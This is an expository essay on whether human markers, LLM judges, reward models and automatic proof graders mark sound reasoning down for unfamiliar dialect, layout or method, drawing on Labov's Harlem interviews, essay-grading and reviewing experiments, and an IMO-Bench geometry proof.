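# Can AI training and evaluation recognise sound reasoning in an unconventional form?

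## What is being judged, and who judges it

Language models learn to reason partly from grades. People, other models and automatic checkers mark a model's answers right or wrong, better or worse. Those marks guide the model's training and determine its place in published rankings. Graders may mark down sound reasoning because it uses a dialect, layout or cultural style they do not expect, or because it reaches the answer by a route they do not know. They can also pass a faulty argument that has the usual form of a good one.

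Take a small piece of arithmetic, first as a textbook would put it:

> Every whole number divisible by 6 is divisible by 3. The number 100 is not divisible by 3. Therefore 100 is not divisible by 6.

And as someone might say it aloud:

> Six don't go into a hundred. Anything six goes into, three goes into too, and three don't go into a hundred.

The speaker puts the conclusion first, leaves out "therefore", and says "don't" where the textbook has "is not". Both versions draw the same conclusion from the same two premises by the same step. A grader who gives the spoken version a lower mark is reacting to something other than the reasoning.

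Logicians describe what the versions have in common as validity and soundness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, an argument is valid if its premises could not be true while its conclusion was false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. A valid argument can therefore be unsound. For example, the argument "all toasters are made of gold, and all things made of gold are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices" is valid, but its premises and conclusion are false. A less obvious example is the argument that 100 is not divisible by 6 because every multiple of 6 is a multiple of 12 and 100 is not a multiple of 12. The step is valid and the conclusion is true, but the first premise is false (18 is a counterexample), so the argument is unsound and the answer is right by luck.

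Much of the reasoning that people grade, such as that in a history essay, only makes its conclusion likely. Stanford University's *Validity and Invalidity, Soundness and Unsoundness* calls such arguments inductive, and the strict definition of soundness does not cover them. "Sound" is therefore used slightly more broadly here to mean that the steps support the conclusion and the premises are true or properly granted, like the premise in a word problem that a train leaves at noon.

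"Form" here means an argument's dialect, wording, layout, order and length, and anything else that could change while the premises, steps and conclusion stayed the same. This is nearly the opposite of what logicians call "logical form", which is the pattern that remains when an argument's subject matter is removed. A grader still has to work out the logic from the wording, which can mislead. The encyclopedia's example is a pair of sentences, "Tony is a ferocious tiger" and "Clinton is a lame duck", which have the same grammar but support quite different conclusions. A grader who misreads an unfamiliar dialect may therefore assess a different argument from the one the writer made.

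Someone could also show that 6 does not divide 100 by counting sixes, since sixteen of them make 96, which leaves 4. This proof differs from the first in content because it has different premises and steps. A grader whose mark scheme mentions only divisibility by 3 may fail it, and tolerance for dialect will not help, because the grader has to follow new mathematics. So a grader can mark down the spoken version, fail to follow the counting version, or accept the version about multiples of 12. These are separate faults, and testing for one gives little information about the other two.

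### The evaluators

Human markers came first. A teacher or examiner usually works from a reference solution or from a rubric listing the steps that earn credit. Annotators who supply data for AI training more often pick the better of two answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website that collects this kind of comparison. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes for one, and only then learns which models wrote them. The site uses the votes to rank models on a leaderboard.

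An LLM judge is a language model prompted to mark answers. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of verdict it can be prompted to give: a score, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a selection from several options. A benchmark then reports the share of answers the judge accepted, or the share of comparisons a model won. Developers also use these verdicts as preference data for training, as Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He reproduces a widely copied prompt that tells the judge to disregard the length and order of the answers but does not mention dialect or layout.

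A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single score. It is typically a language model with a small extra layer that produces the score. Developers fit it to human or AI preferences, then train a second model to write answers that score highly. If the annotators liked an answer partly for its reasoning and partly for its tidy headings, the score combines both without showing how much each contributed.

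A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and its scores can serve as rewards in training or help to pick the best of several attempts. According to Lambert, its training labels mark a step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and they sit at the end of the step, often at a line break. Layout matters because the solution has to be divided into steps, and a single running paragraph has fewer obvious places to divide it.

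A verifier compares the final answer with a known correct one and marks it right or wrong. Mathematics benchmarks count the answers marked right to get a score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model receives a reward for an accepted answer, and a training algorithm uses that reward to update the model. A verifier that looks only at the final answer cannot penalise dialect in the working. For the same reason, it accepts the argument about multiples of 12.

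### From preferences to scores

When annotators choose between pairs of answers, someone has to turn the choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to the power of a score r gives

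P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The probability a reward model assigns to one answer being preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding ten points to every score leaves each probability unchanged. To train the model, developers minimise −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected) over a large set of comparisons, which pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

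Suppose A is the sounder answer and leads B by 1 point on substance. Sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so A wins 73% of the time. Now suppose the same annotators take 1.5 points off A for its dialect or layout. The gap becomes −0.5, and A wins only 38% of the time. The annotators still count A's lead on substance in full, but the weaker answer now wins most comparisons. A reward model that fits these votes well will learn the gap of −0.5, and a language model trained with it will get a higher reward for writing like B.

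We can't tell from the votes alone how the −0.5 came about. Annotators who ignored style and found A's reasoning a little worse would produce the same 38%. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to separate the two effects by adding style terms to the formula. These terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists. The length difference is divided by the combined length, so 20 extra tokens (word fragments) count far more when added to a 20-token answer than to a 500-token one. With style held constant, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of 2024, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. Of the style terms, length had by far the largest effect.

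Li and colleagues call this analysis observational. An answer may be longer because it includes an explanation, in which case the adjustment takes away credit it deserved. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later extension to emotional tone, comes with the same caveat. To avoid this problem, a researcher has to deliberately change the form while keeping the content the same.

### Content-matched pairs

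A content-matched pair is two texts that carry the same reasoning in different forms. The researcher shows both to the same evaluator, and any difference in score is style bias. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to test LLM judges. A judge compared two answers, a language model rewrote one of them under instructions to preserve its correctness and meaning, and the judge compared the two again. Because judges sometimes change their verdicts even when the text stays the same, the study also measured how often this happened. On 500 mathematics and science questions, repeating the comparison with unchanged text altered at most 3% of verdicts for any of the six judges. Giving an answer an emotional tone altered between 20% and 35%. The judges date from 2024, so the exact figures are out of date, but the comparison with a bare repeat is worth copying.

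More recent work still finds that judges react to layout. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with identical content, one version in plain prose and the other in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bold type and lists. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five models chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average, which suggests that the formatting did not make the answers much easier to read. With so few pairs, though, the human figure could easily be off by ten percentage points.

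Reward models can rely on layout even more. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) noticed that every correct mathematics solution in a standard test set happened to put its final answer in a typeset box, while every incorrect one put it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats without changing the mathematics could lower the rate at which a reward model ranked the correct solution higher from over 95% to 73%. In most of their other tests, they made the same change to both answers and checked only whether the ranking stayed the same. This is sensible because wrapping an answer in stray quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably makes it worse, so a lower score for that answer alone would prove nothing.

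The method's persistent weakness is the rewrite. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) acknowledges that a perfect counterfactual text, with one attribute changed and all else equal, is out of reach, and that rewrites by a language model only approximate it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, show how badly this approximation can mislead. They added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, and asked GPT-4o to change the first letter and nothing else. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, but GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling, so a naive comparison would have attributed the two-point gain to the first letter.

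To correct for the rewriter's unwanted changes, Reber and colleagues rewrite each text twice, first changing the feature under study and then changing it back, and compare the two rewrites. The second rewrite of the review scored −5.6, the same as the first, so the apparent effect of the vowel disappeared. This method works if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score adds to the effect under study. The first condition probably holds less well for dialect, because a language model that writes Standard English better than African American English will make different errors in each direction, and those errors will not cancel. Reber and colleagues also admit that nobody has a ground truth for the quality of a rewrite.

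Human writers take longer to rewrite problems, but they are safer for dialect. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 reasoning problems. The speakers edited one another's versions for naturalness, and people who did not speak the dialect checked that every number and condition had been kept. The study tested models that answer questions, so its results do not carry over to graders, but one result is relevant to test design. When the researchers inserted dialect features into the problems artificially, the models' scores fell by less than they did on the human versions, which suggests that an artificial rewrite can hide an effect as well as create a false one.

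Somebody should check the rewritten texts, whoever produces them. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) had three people rate each of 250 pairs on a five-point scale, where 3 meant that the two texts were equally good. Finding no difference would have been weak evidence of equal quality, because a small or noisy sample can miss a real difference. The study therefore set a margin in advance and tested whether the average rating was within 0.30 of 3. It was on every measure, though the averages for overall quality were slightly below 3, at 2.94 and 2.97. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) instead used rules that change only spelling and punctuation, and did not check the results item by item. Even a pair that passes such a check may differ in clarity, and people have long disputed whether human markers may fairly count clarity, or form in general, as evidence of quality.

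### Two kinds of error

A false negative occurs when the evaluator rejects or marks down sound or correct work, and a false positive occurs when it accepts or marks up unsound or wrong work. A study that reports only false negatives can make a useless grader look fair. For example, an LLM judge that accepts everything never rejects a sound answer in any dialect, but as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, it also gives every model a score of 100%.

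Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers do not generally cancel out either. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a model's true accuracy is θ, its expected score is 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ). A model that is right half the time scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The score is too high for models with a true accuracy below 75% and too low for those above it, so the judge makes weak and strong models look more alike than they are.

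The error rates may also differ by form. Suppose the same judge rejects 10% of right answers in Standard English and 30% of right answers in a dialect, and accepts 30% of wrong answers in both. If 80% of the answers in each form are right, the Standard English answers will score 78% and the dialect answers 62%. A single error rate for the whole test would obscure this difference, so a study of style bias needs to measure both rates separately for each form. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly requires anyone comparing models to justify applying one set of error rates to all of them.

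A raw score s can be corrected using a, the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and b, the share of wrong answers that it rejects. The corrected accuracy is (s + b − 1) / (a + b − 1). For the first judge, a raw score of 60% becomes (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. The researcher has to estimate a and b from answers that people have also marked, and in one of the paper's examples it takes about 200 of them to narrow the result to a range of ten points. The formula corrects the average without identifying which answers the judge got wrong, so it is of little use in training, where each answer is rewarded separately.

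## Human readers: Labov's two speakers and later experiments

In the 1960s, some American educational psychologists blamed the poor school results of inner-city Black children on a lack of language. One of them, Carl Bereiter, worked with four-year-olds in Urbana, Illinois, and called such children's speech "a basically non-logical mode of expressive behavior". In the preschool programme he then designed, if a child answered "Where is the squirrel?" with "In the tree", the teacher was to make the child say "The squirrel is in the tree". The linguist William Labov replied in *The logic of nonstandard English* (1969) that these psychologists had mistaken a difference of dialect for a failure of logic. His best-known evidence compares two speakers his team recorded in Harlem.

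### Larry's argument about heaven

Larry H. was fifteen and spoke African American English, which Labov called Black English Vernacular. The interviewer, John Lewis, asked him what happens to the spirit after death. Larry said some people say the good go to heaven and the bad to hell, but "your spirit goin' to hell anyway, good or bad". Asked why, he said he had seen "black gods, pink gods, white gods, all color gods" and that nobody knows there really is a God. He concluded that nobody is going to heaven, because "it ain't no heaven for you to go to".

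In a magazine version of the essay, *Academic Ignorance and Black Intelligence* (1972), Labov restates this as a chain of steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Everyone has a different picture of God.
2. So nobody really knows that God exists.
3. If heaven exists, God made it.
4. If God does not exist, he cannot have made heaven.
5. So heaven does not exist.
6. Nobody can go to a place that does not exist.
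7. So you cannot go to heaven.
8. So you are going to hell.

Larry never states steps 3 and 4. Labov added them to connect what Larry says about God with what he says about heaven. Both additions are plausible, and readers routinely fill in such steps in spoken arguments.

Step 2 does not strictly follow from step 1. Witnesses can disagree about a burglar's height and hair even when an empty safe leaves no doubt that there was a burglar. The step works better as an inductive argument, because if believers had learned about God from a common source, one might expect their descriptions to agree more than they do.

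The argument fails at step 5, which needs the premise that God does not exist, while step 2 is only that nobody knows whether God exists. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it does not follow that the number is odd. Labov admits that Larry bends the rules of logic here, and says that Larry was playing a game with ideas in which the speakers had no commitment to the propositions. The premises do support a weaker conclusion than Larry's, that nobody who accepts step 3 can claim to know that there is a heaven. Anyone who knew that heaven existed and that only God could have made it would be in a position to know that God exists, and by step 2 nobody knows that. This is enough to answer people who confidently promise heaven to the good.

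Step 7 follows from 5 and 6. Step 8 also needs the premise that every spirit goes to one place or the other, which the people Larry is arguing against would probably grant. But the reasoning that removed heaven would also remove hell, as Lewis's question pointed out. Larry answered that there is no hell, "'cause this is hell right here". Labov calls the answer decisive because the conclusion about heaven still stands. Lewis's question threatened step 8, however, and Larry keeps the word "hell" only by changing its meaning from the place a spirit goes after death to life in Harlem.

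Larry reasons better a little later, in an exchange that Labov quotes without numbering the steps. Lewis asked him to suppose that God exists and to say whether God is white or black. Larry said white, because white people have everything and Black people have nothing, and a black God would not have arranged things that way. Larry can take the supposition and the choice of two colours for granted because they came from the question. His conclusion follows if we add the unspoken premise that a God looks after people of his own colour, though one can reject that premise.

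### Charles M. and the critics

Charles M., a college-educated, upper-middle-class Black man, was answering a different question, whether anyone can get a dead person to visit them in a dream. He said that his parents believed dreams sometimes come true, but that his own dreams never had and he did not believe it. He then spoke for about a hundred words on witchcraft. Labov says that the basic proposition of this part is "But I believe in witchcraft", and that removing the repetitions and fashionable words leaves only two more short sentences. He writes that without the padding Charles "appears as something less than a first-rate thinker", and that listeners think well of him at first only because they have learned to associate verbosity with education.

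Labov added two premises to Larry's argument, but he cut content from Charles's. He left out that Charles limits his claim to certain cultures, and he left out Charles's explanation of how witchcraft might work. Charles suggests that people put themselves into a state of mind, or someone gives them a substance that does so, and that the result could be considered witchcraft. This is closer to a psychological explanation than to a belief in magic. Labov lists "intoxicate" among the words that merely sound educated, but it names part of the mechanism.

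The philosopher David Cooper objected in 1984 that Labov had treated the two men unevenly. *Cooper, Labov, Larry and Charles* (2022), a chapter that Christopher Winch first published as an article in 1985, calls Cooper's demonstration highly damaging to parts of Labov's case. It adds that by then hardly anyone still supported Labov's view that lower-class speech was superior to middle-class speech. Labov's account of his opponents has also drawn criticism. He linked the psychologists' theory to the British sociologist Basil Bernstein, but *Re-reading and rehabilitating Basil Bernstein* (Bolander and Watts, 2009) defends Bernstein against the charge of having thought working-class language deficient. Bernstein complained in 1997 that Labov's essay had been "enthusiastically reprinted but rarely analyzed in its own terms".

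Labov also chose both speakers, and he acknowledges that he offers no systematic quantitative evidence for the contrast. The two men differed in age, faced different interviewers and answered different questions. Their passages differ in reasoning as well as wording, and Labov reports no listeners' ratings of either. We therefore cannot use the comparison to measure how much a listener's opinion depends on dialect.

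Larry's answer about God's colour can still refute Bereiter's claim that a whole group's speech is non-logical, because a claim that general needs only one clear counterexample. Labov's grammatical argument does not depend on the two speakers. Bereiter had cited "They mine" as a series of badly connected words. Labov showed that speakers of the dialect leave out "is" and "are" only where standard English allows a contraction. "They mine" matches "They're mine", but no speaker ends a sentence with "That's what they", just as nobody says "That's what they're". Russian, Hungarian and Arabic also omit the verb in the present tense. A marker who takes the missing verb for a missing logical connection has misunderstood the grammar.

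The objection doesn't undermine the interviews with Leon, aged eight, either. In the first, he gave only very short answers, most often "Nope". For the second, the same interviewer brought potato chips and Leon's best friend, sat on the floor and introduced taboo words. The two boys talked so eagerly that they kept interrupting each other. Labov's team changed four things at once, so we can't tell which mattered. But a psychologist with only the first recording would have had no reasoning to assess, and might have concluded that Leon couldn't reason.

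### Essay markers in Georgia

To find out how markers react to dialect, a researcher has to keep the argument fixed. Johnson and VanBrackle (2012), in *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, did this in a real examination. Students in Georgia's public university system had to pass an hour-long essay test to continue their studies, and needed a pass from two of three markers. In 1974, 37% of students at the state's three predominantly Black colleges passed, against 71.4% across the system. These figures don't show how much of the gap came from markers' attitudes and how much from differences in schooling.

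Johnson and VanBrackle took three essays from earlier years, of which one had failed, one had passed and one had earned a high pass. They corrected all the surface errors, then made three versions of each essay by inserting eight features typical of African American English, eight errors typical of second-language writers, or eight errors typical of writers of standard English. For convenience they call all of these "errors", but they note that linguists regard the first set as features of a dialect. The test's administrator added the nine texts to the ordinary online marking. The markers, who all had graduate training in English, did not know they were taking part in a study. Johnson and VanBrackle merged repeated ratings by the same marker, which reduced the total from 430 to 358, or about 40 for each text.

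Each figure below is an odds ratio, which is the odds that the African American English version of an essay failed divided by the odds that another version of the same essay failed.

| Original grade of the essay | Compared with second-language errors | Compared with standard-English errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 4.2 | about 2 (implied by other figures) |
| Pass | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| High pass | 4.2 | 9.1 |

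Johnson and VanBrackle overstate the effect by describing the essays as so many "times as likely" to fail. If 20% of markers failed the passing essay when it had standard-English errors, the odds of failure would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by the odds ratio of 6.1 gives about 1.5 to 1, or a failure rate of 60%, which is three times as high rather than six.

Even so, the effect is large. The odds of failing were about three times as high for the originally passing essay with African American English features as for the originally failing essay with second-language errors. Markers were also somewhat inconsistent, as the grades differed in 12 of the 72 cases where one marker rated the same text more than once. This makes individual grades unreliable, but it should affect all versions about equally.

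The markers may simply have thought some errors more serious than others, which is harder to rule out. The standard-English errors included misspellings such as "heathy", unnecessary commas and a sentence that ended with a preposition, whereas the dialect versions had forms such as "hisself" and "my brother friends". Many English teachers would penalise the dialect forms more, whoever they thought the writer was. The failing essay is a useful check because its dialect and standard-English versions shared two errors, "has" with a plural subject and "was" for "were". The gap between those versions was the smallest of the three essays, and Johnson and VanBrackle do not list it among their significant results. The comparison between dialect and second-language errors is fairer because most of the second-language errors were also grammatical, and that gap is wide for all three essays.

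The study's other main finding, leniency towards second-language writers, is less secure. The odds of failure with second-language errors, relative to standard-English errors, were about 0.5 for the failing essay, 0.8 for the passing essay and 2.2 for the essay with a high pass (dividing one column of the table by the other). Readers were consistently lenient towards second-language errors only in comparison with African American English. Earlier research was also mixed. Of the studies that Johnson and VanBrackle review, two found that readers were harsher on second-language errors and two found that they were more forgiving.

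The examination also tested standard written English. Its instructions listed serious grammatical errors as a reason to fail an essay, and each marker gave one overall grade, so a marker could have thought the argument good and still failed the essay on its grammar. Johnson and VanBrackle suggest that markers who understood the dialect better might grade differently. Lewis (2018), in *A critique of the principle of error correction*, doubts this kind of remedy and argues that sociolinguists have had limited success in changing society by correcting the beliefs of people in authority.

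### Reviewers of the same abstract

Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, came closer to testing judgements of the reasoning, because they asked scholars to rate "scientific quality" separately from clarity. They took four real abstracts on communication and its disorders, each 200 to 300 words long, and made two versions of each. They edited one version into standard academic English. For the other, one translator translated the abstract into Chinese and another translated it back into English. The researchers then corrected any changes to the science and made sure the English was unusual but comprehensible. In one abstract, for example, "the development of tone in bilingual children" became "development of the tone in bilingual child".

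Of the 102 people who responded to the survey, six saw no abstracts because of a technical fault and another 43 rated none, which left 37 complete and 16 partial responses. Each abstract should have appeared in both versions, but because of a set-up error, half the participants saw all four in standard English, so two of the abstracts never appeared in non-standard form.

Non-standard abstracts received lower ratings for scientific quality (b = −1.34, p = .048) in the preregistered analysis, which the researchers ran without one planned term because of the set-up error. If the coefficient is in log-odds, as is usual for such models, the odds of a rating above any given point on the five-point scale were about a quarter of those for standard abstracts. The 95% interval runs from less than a tenth to almost no difference.

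Other ways of handling the damaged data gave weaker results. With only the people who rated every abstract, the effect was −0.94 (p = .184). With only the two abstracts that appeared in both versions, it was −0.72 (p = .209), and one of those two showed no clear drop. The researchers prefer to test whether participants who saw these two abstracts in non-standard English rated them lower relative to the other two. They did (p = .033), but the researchers chose this test after seeing how the survey had gone wrong, and say that such p-values cannot support strong conclusions.

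All the estimates point in the same direction, but they come from overlapping sets of ratings, so they are not independent confirmations. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues call their results statistically inconclusive. They also did not check whether participants understood both versions equally well, so some ratings may have been lower because readers misunderstood the research.

The observational studies are also inconclusive. The same paper lists eleven studies since 2016 that bear on whether academic publishing treats second-language writers unfairly, and classes four as "yes", two as "no" and five as "maybe". Much of this work uses interviews and publication counts, neither of which holds the research constant while varying the language.

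### When judging by form makes sense

Markers and reviewers have a reasonable defence for judging an argument by its form, which anyone can take in at a glance, because checking the reasoning takes time. Suppose that an editor has 1,000 odd-looking submissions, 10 of which are sound. If she rejects them all unread, she is right 990 times. If each takes an hour to check, checking them all takes 1,000 hours, or 100 hours for every sound submission. Unless a sound submission is worth more than 100 hours of her time, she does better to reject them all unread. Mathematicians make a similar calculation when they ignore unsolicited proofs of famous conjectures.

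Her policy is 99% accurate, but its false negative rate is 100% because it rejects every sound submission. She saves the hours at the expense of the ten writers and whoever would have used their work. She is also unlikely to discover her mistake. If she audits 50 of the rejected submissions at random, there is a 60% chance that she will find no sound ones, and if the number of sound submissions rises to 30 next year, her records won't show it.

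She could also start by spending two minutes checking the main step of each argument. Suppose this check lets through nine of the ten sound submissions and 5% of the others. She would then have about 59 left to read in full, and the whole job would take around 92 hours. These figures are invented, and some arguments have no main step that a reader can test in two minutes. When there is one, a quick check of content will usually be a better filter than form.

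The defence also applies mainly to work that nobody has checked. Once a reader has followed every step and accepted the premises, the dialect gives no further information about whether the argument is sound. The Georgia markers had the whole essay, so they could have checked its argument.

A reviewer with only an abstract, however, cannot inspect the data. She might reasonably suspect that someone who was careless with grammar was careless with measurements too, but that inference works only if the unusual grammar comes from carelessness. A second-language writer who leaves out "the" may have checked the sentence three times, and a student who writes "my brother friends" may be following the rule of his dialect. Johnson and VanBrackle had heard fellow markers mistake dialect features for a lack of effort, calling them "lazy" or "careless".

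### Polish after AI writing tools

Form can be good evidence of soundness when sound and unsound work tend to look different, but that difference can disappear. Suppose that 20 of every 100 papers are sound, and that 80% of the sound papers but only 20% of the unsound ones are well written. Then 16 sound and 16 unsound papers are well written, so a well-written paper has a 50% chance of being sound, compared with 20% for all papers. If the weaker authors get a writing tool and 80% of the unsound papers become well written too, there are 16 sound and 64 unsound well-written papers. The chance that a well-written paper is sound falls back to 20%, so good writing is no longer evidence of soundness.

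Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, found a change of this kind in scientific papers. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect help from a language model, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and looked in later abstracts for the word frequencies typical of the rewrites. They measured writing complexity with a standard readability formula based on sentence length and syllables per word. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

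More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of language-model use, but with a lower chance among papers with such signs. The researchers found the same reversal when they counted syllables per word, participial clauses or promotional language, and in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference in 2024.

Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex machine-written prose often hides weak research, but their data allow other explanations. Publication and review scores depend on reviewers' judgments, so the earlier link between complex prose and success may partly show that reviewers liked complex prose, whatever its substance. Reviewers who had learned to recognise and dislike machine-like prose could also have reversed that link, even if the research was equally good. Complexity is also an imperfect measure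 of polish, since a clear writer who uses short sentences scores low on it. The researchers warn that the study does not establish cause and that their detector misses authors who heavily edit the model's text. Whichever explanation is right, a reviewer who kept treating complex prose as a sign of merit would have misjudged the papers written with a model's help.

The change in style is widespread. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024, while sentence structure became simpler. The shift was stronger among scholars working where English is not the native language. This fits the gains in output that Kusumegi and colleagues report. After authors with Asian names at Asian institutions began to use language models, their output rose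 by 43% to 89%, depending on the repository, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. The groupings are approximate because the researchers inferred them from names and affiliations, but the writers most disadvantaged by the old reliance on polish seem to have gained most from the tools.

They may not keep the advantage. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that reviewers who can no longer rely on good prose may turn more to an author's reputation and institution. Stanford HAI's *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* describes a study of nearly 80,000 peer reviews from a large computer science conference. The study found signs of bias against authors from countries where English is less widely spoken, and these persisted after AI writing tools arrived. Lepp, one of the researchers, suggests that a reviewer with a subconscious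 bias against people from China will express it in other ways when they can no longer criticise the language. Differences in the research itself could explain part of the apparent bias. But if Lepp is right, reviewers had been using unusual English partly as a sign of who the author was, and they still have other signs after the English is corrected.

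## A novel olympiad proof and an automatic grader

Unfamiliar mathematics can mislead a grader, just as unfamiliar English can. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a geometry proof that used a method outside the mark scheme. A human expert gave the proof 6 points out of 7, and an automatic grader gave it 0.

The proof comes from IMO-Bench, a Google DeepMind set of tests based on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs, and markers score each one from 0 to 7. The proof-writing part of IMO-Bench has 30 basic and 30 advanced problems in this style. Human experts graded language models' proofs for these problems, but expert time is expensive, so the team also built an LLM judge, ProofAutoGrader, by prompting Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Software can check a proof written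 in a formal language with near certainty, but these proofs were in ordinary mathematical prose.

### How the grader works

ProofAutoGrader receives the problem, a reference solution, marking guidelines for that problem and the proof to be graded. Its prompt describes the reference solution as one valid approach, so a proof can earn full marks without following it. After checking every step, the grader must choose one of four scores:

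- 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, even if it includes abandoned attempts
- 6 for a sound core argument with minor errors or small gaps
- 1 for substantial progress that the guidelines explicitly mention
- 0 for anything else

Human experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7.

The rule for a score of 1 puts new methods at a disadvantage, because the guidelines can only include steps their writer foresaw. A half-finished proof can earn the point if it follows the expected route, but will generally get 0 if it gets just as far by a new one. A new proof with a flaw also usually gets 0, unless the grader considers the flaw minor, in which case it gets 6.

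Luong and colleagues say that solutions rarely fall completely outside a rubric, which usually covers the one or two most common approaches. But this experience comes from human contests, and language models may choose different methods.

### The proof with a missing condition

In problem PB-Basic-027, the angles of triangle ABC are all less than 90°. D lies on AC with BD perpendicular to AC, and E lies on AB with CE perpendicular to AB. Reflecting E in the lines AC and BC gives the points E₁ and E₂. The circle through C, E₁ and E₂ has centre O and meets AC again at X. The task is to prove that XO is perpendicular to DE.

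One direct proof finds the angles that XO and DE make with AC. E₁ and E₂ are the same distance from C, so the line CO bisects the angle between CE₁ and CE₂. A calculation then shows that CO makes an angle of 90° − B with AC. XO makes the same angle with AC, because OX and OC are both radii of the circle. DE makes an angle of B with AC. In the triangle formed by the lines XO, DE and AC, these two angles add up to 90°, so the third is a right angle.

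The model's proof instead considered a family of circles through C. Each circle meets AC again at a point X, and meets the lines CE₁ and CE₂ again at points P and Q. The proof's "Key Lemma" was that the angle between AC and the tangent at X is the same for every such circle. If that were true, one could find the angle using whichever circle was most convenient.

The lemma is false as stated, because a circle through C can have its centre almost anywhere, and moving the centre changes the angle. It becomes true if PQ has to keep the same slope. The circles are then scaled copies of one another about the fixed point C, and scaling does not change angles. The human grader gave the proof 6 because this repair is easy and the rest of the solution was complete. ProofAutoGrader gave it 0 because the argument depended entirely on a false lemma with an invalid proof.

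This criticism was accurate. The model's proof of the lemma also wrongly takes a sum of angles to be 180° for every circle, when the sum varies with the slope of PQ. ProofAutoGrader's prompt rules out 6 points for a solution that lacks a proof of a major component, so a strict human marker might also have given less than 6. But a score of 0 means that the proof made no substantial progress, which is hard to defend when it needs only the missing condition and a very short new argument.

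Luong and colleagues conclude that ProofAutoGrader struggles to recognise progress in solutions that the guidelines did not anticipate. This case is weak evidence for that, because the proof had a real flaw as well as a new method. A grader that gives 0 to any proof with a false central lemma would have given this one 0 even if its method were familiar. Luong and colleagues also say that the grader can be too harsh on correct but unconventional solutions, but the proof they print is not quite correct, so it is not an example of this.

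To separate the two causes, a researcher could correct the lemma and resubmit the novel proof. If it then got 7, the unfamiliar method alone was not the obstacle. The researcher could also remove a similar condition from a proof that uses the expected method. If the grader gave that proof 6, the unfamiliar method probably made the same kind of flaw look more serious in the novel proof. Luong and colleagues do not report either test, and one example can't show how often such misgrading happens.

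### Why averages can hide bad marks

ProofAutoGrader looks much better when judged on averages. Luong and colleagues calculated each model's average scores on the basic and advanced problems separately, once from the experts' marks and once from the grader's. Across 14 public models, the correlation between the experts' and the grader's averages was 0.96 for the basic problems and 0.93 for the advanced ones, where 1 means a perfect rising straight-line relationship. Across 170 internal systems, it was 0.87 for the advanced problems.

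Average scores can correlate highly even when the grader makes serious errors on single proofs. The low mark for PB-Basic-027 lowered the model's score on the basic set by 6 of 210 points, or just under 3 percentage points. The experts' scores for the 14 models on that set ranged from 11.9% to 89.0%, so a loss of this size hardly affects the correlation.

Errors in opposite directions also tend to cancel out in an average. Suppose each of the grader's marks had a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is large on a seven-point scale. Averaged over 30 problems, the error would have a standard deviation of about 0.37 points, or 5 percentage points. With scores as widely spread as those of these 14 models, the expected correlation would still be about 0.98.

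Correlation is also unaffected by errors that change every model's score equally. If the grader had added a point to every proof, the correlations would still have been 0.96 and 0.93. This matters because Luong and colleagues found that ProofAutoGrader generally scores too high.

IMO-GradingBench tests graders on single proofs, using 1,000 that experts had already marked. A model had to sort each proof into one of four classes: correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. The classes were roughly equal in size, and random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model, at 54.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ProofAutoGrader runs on, was right 44.3% of the time.

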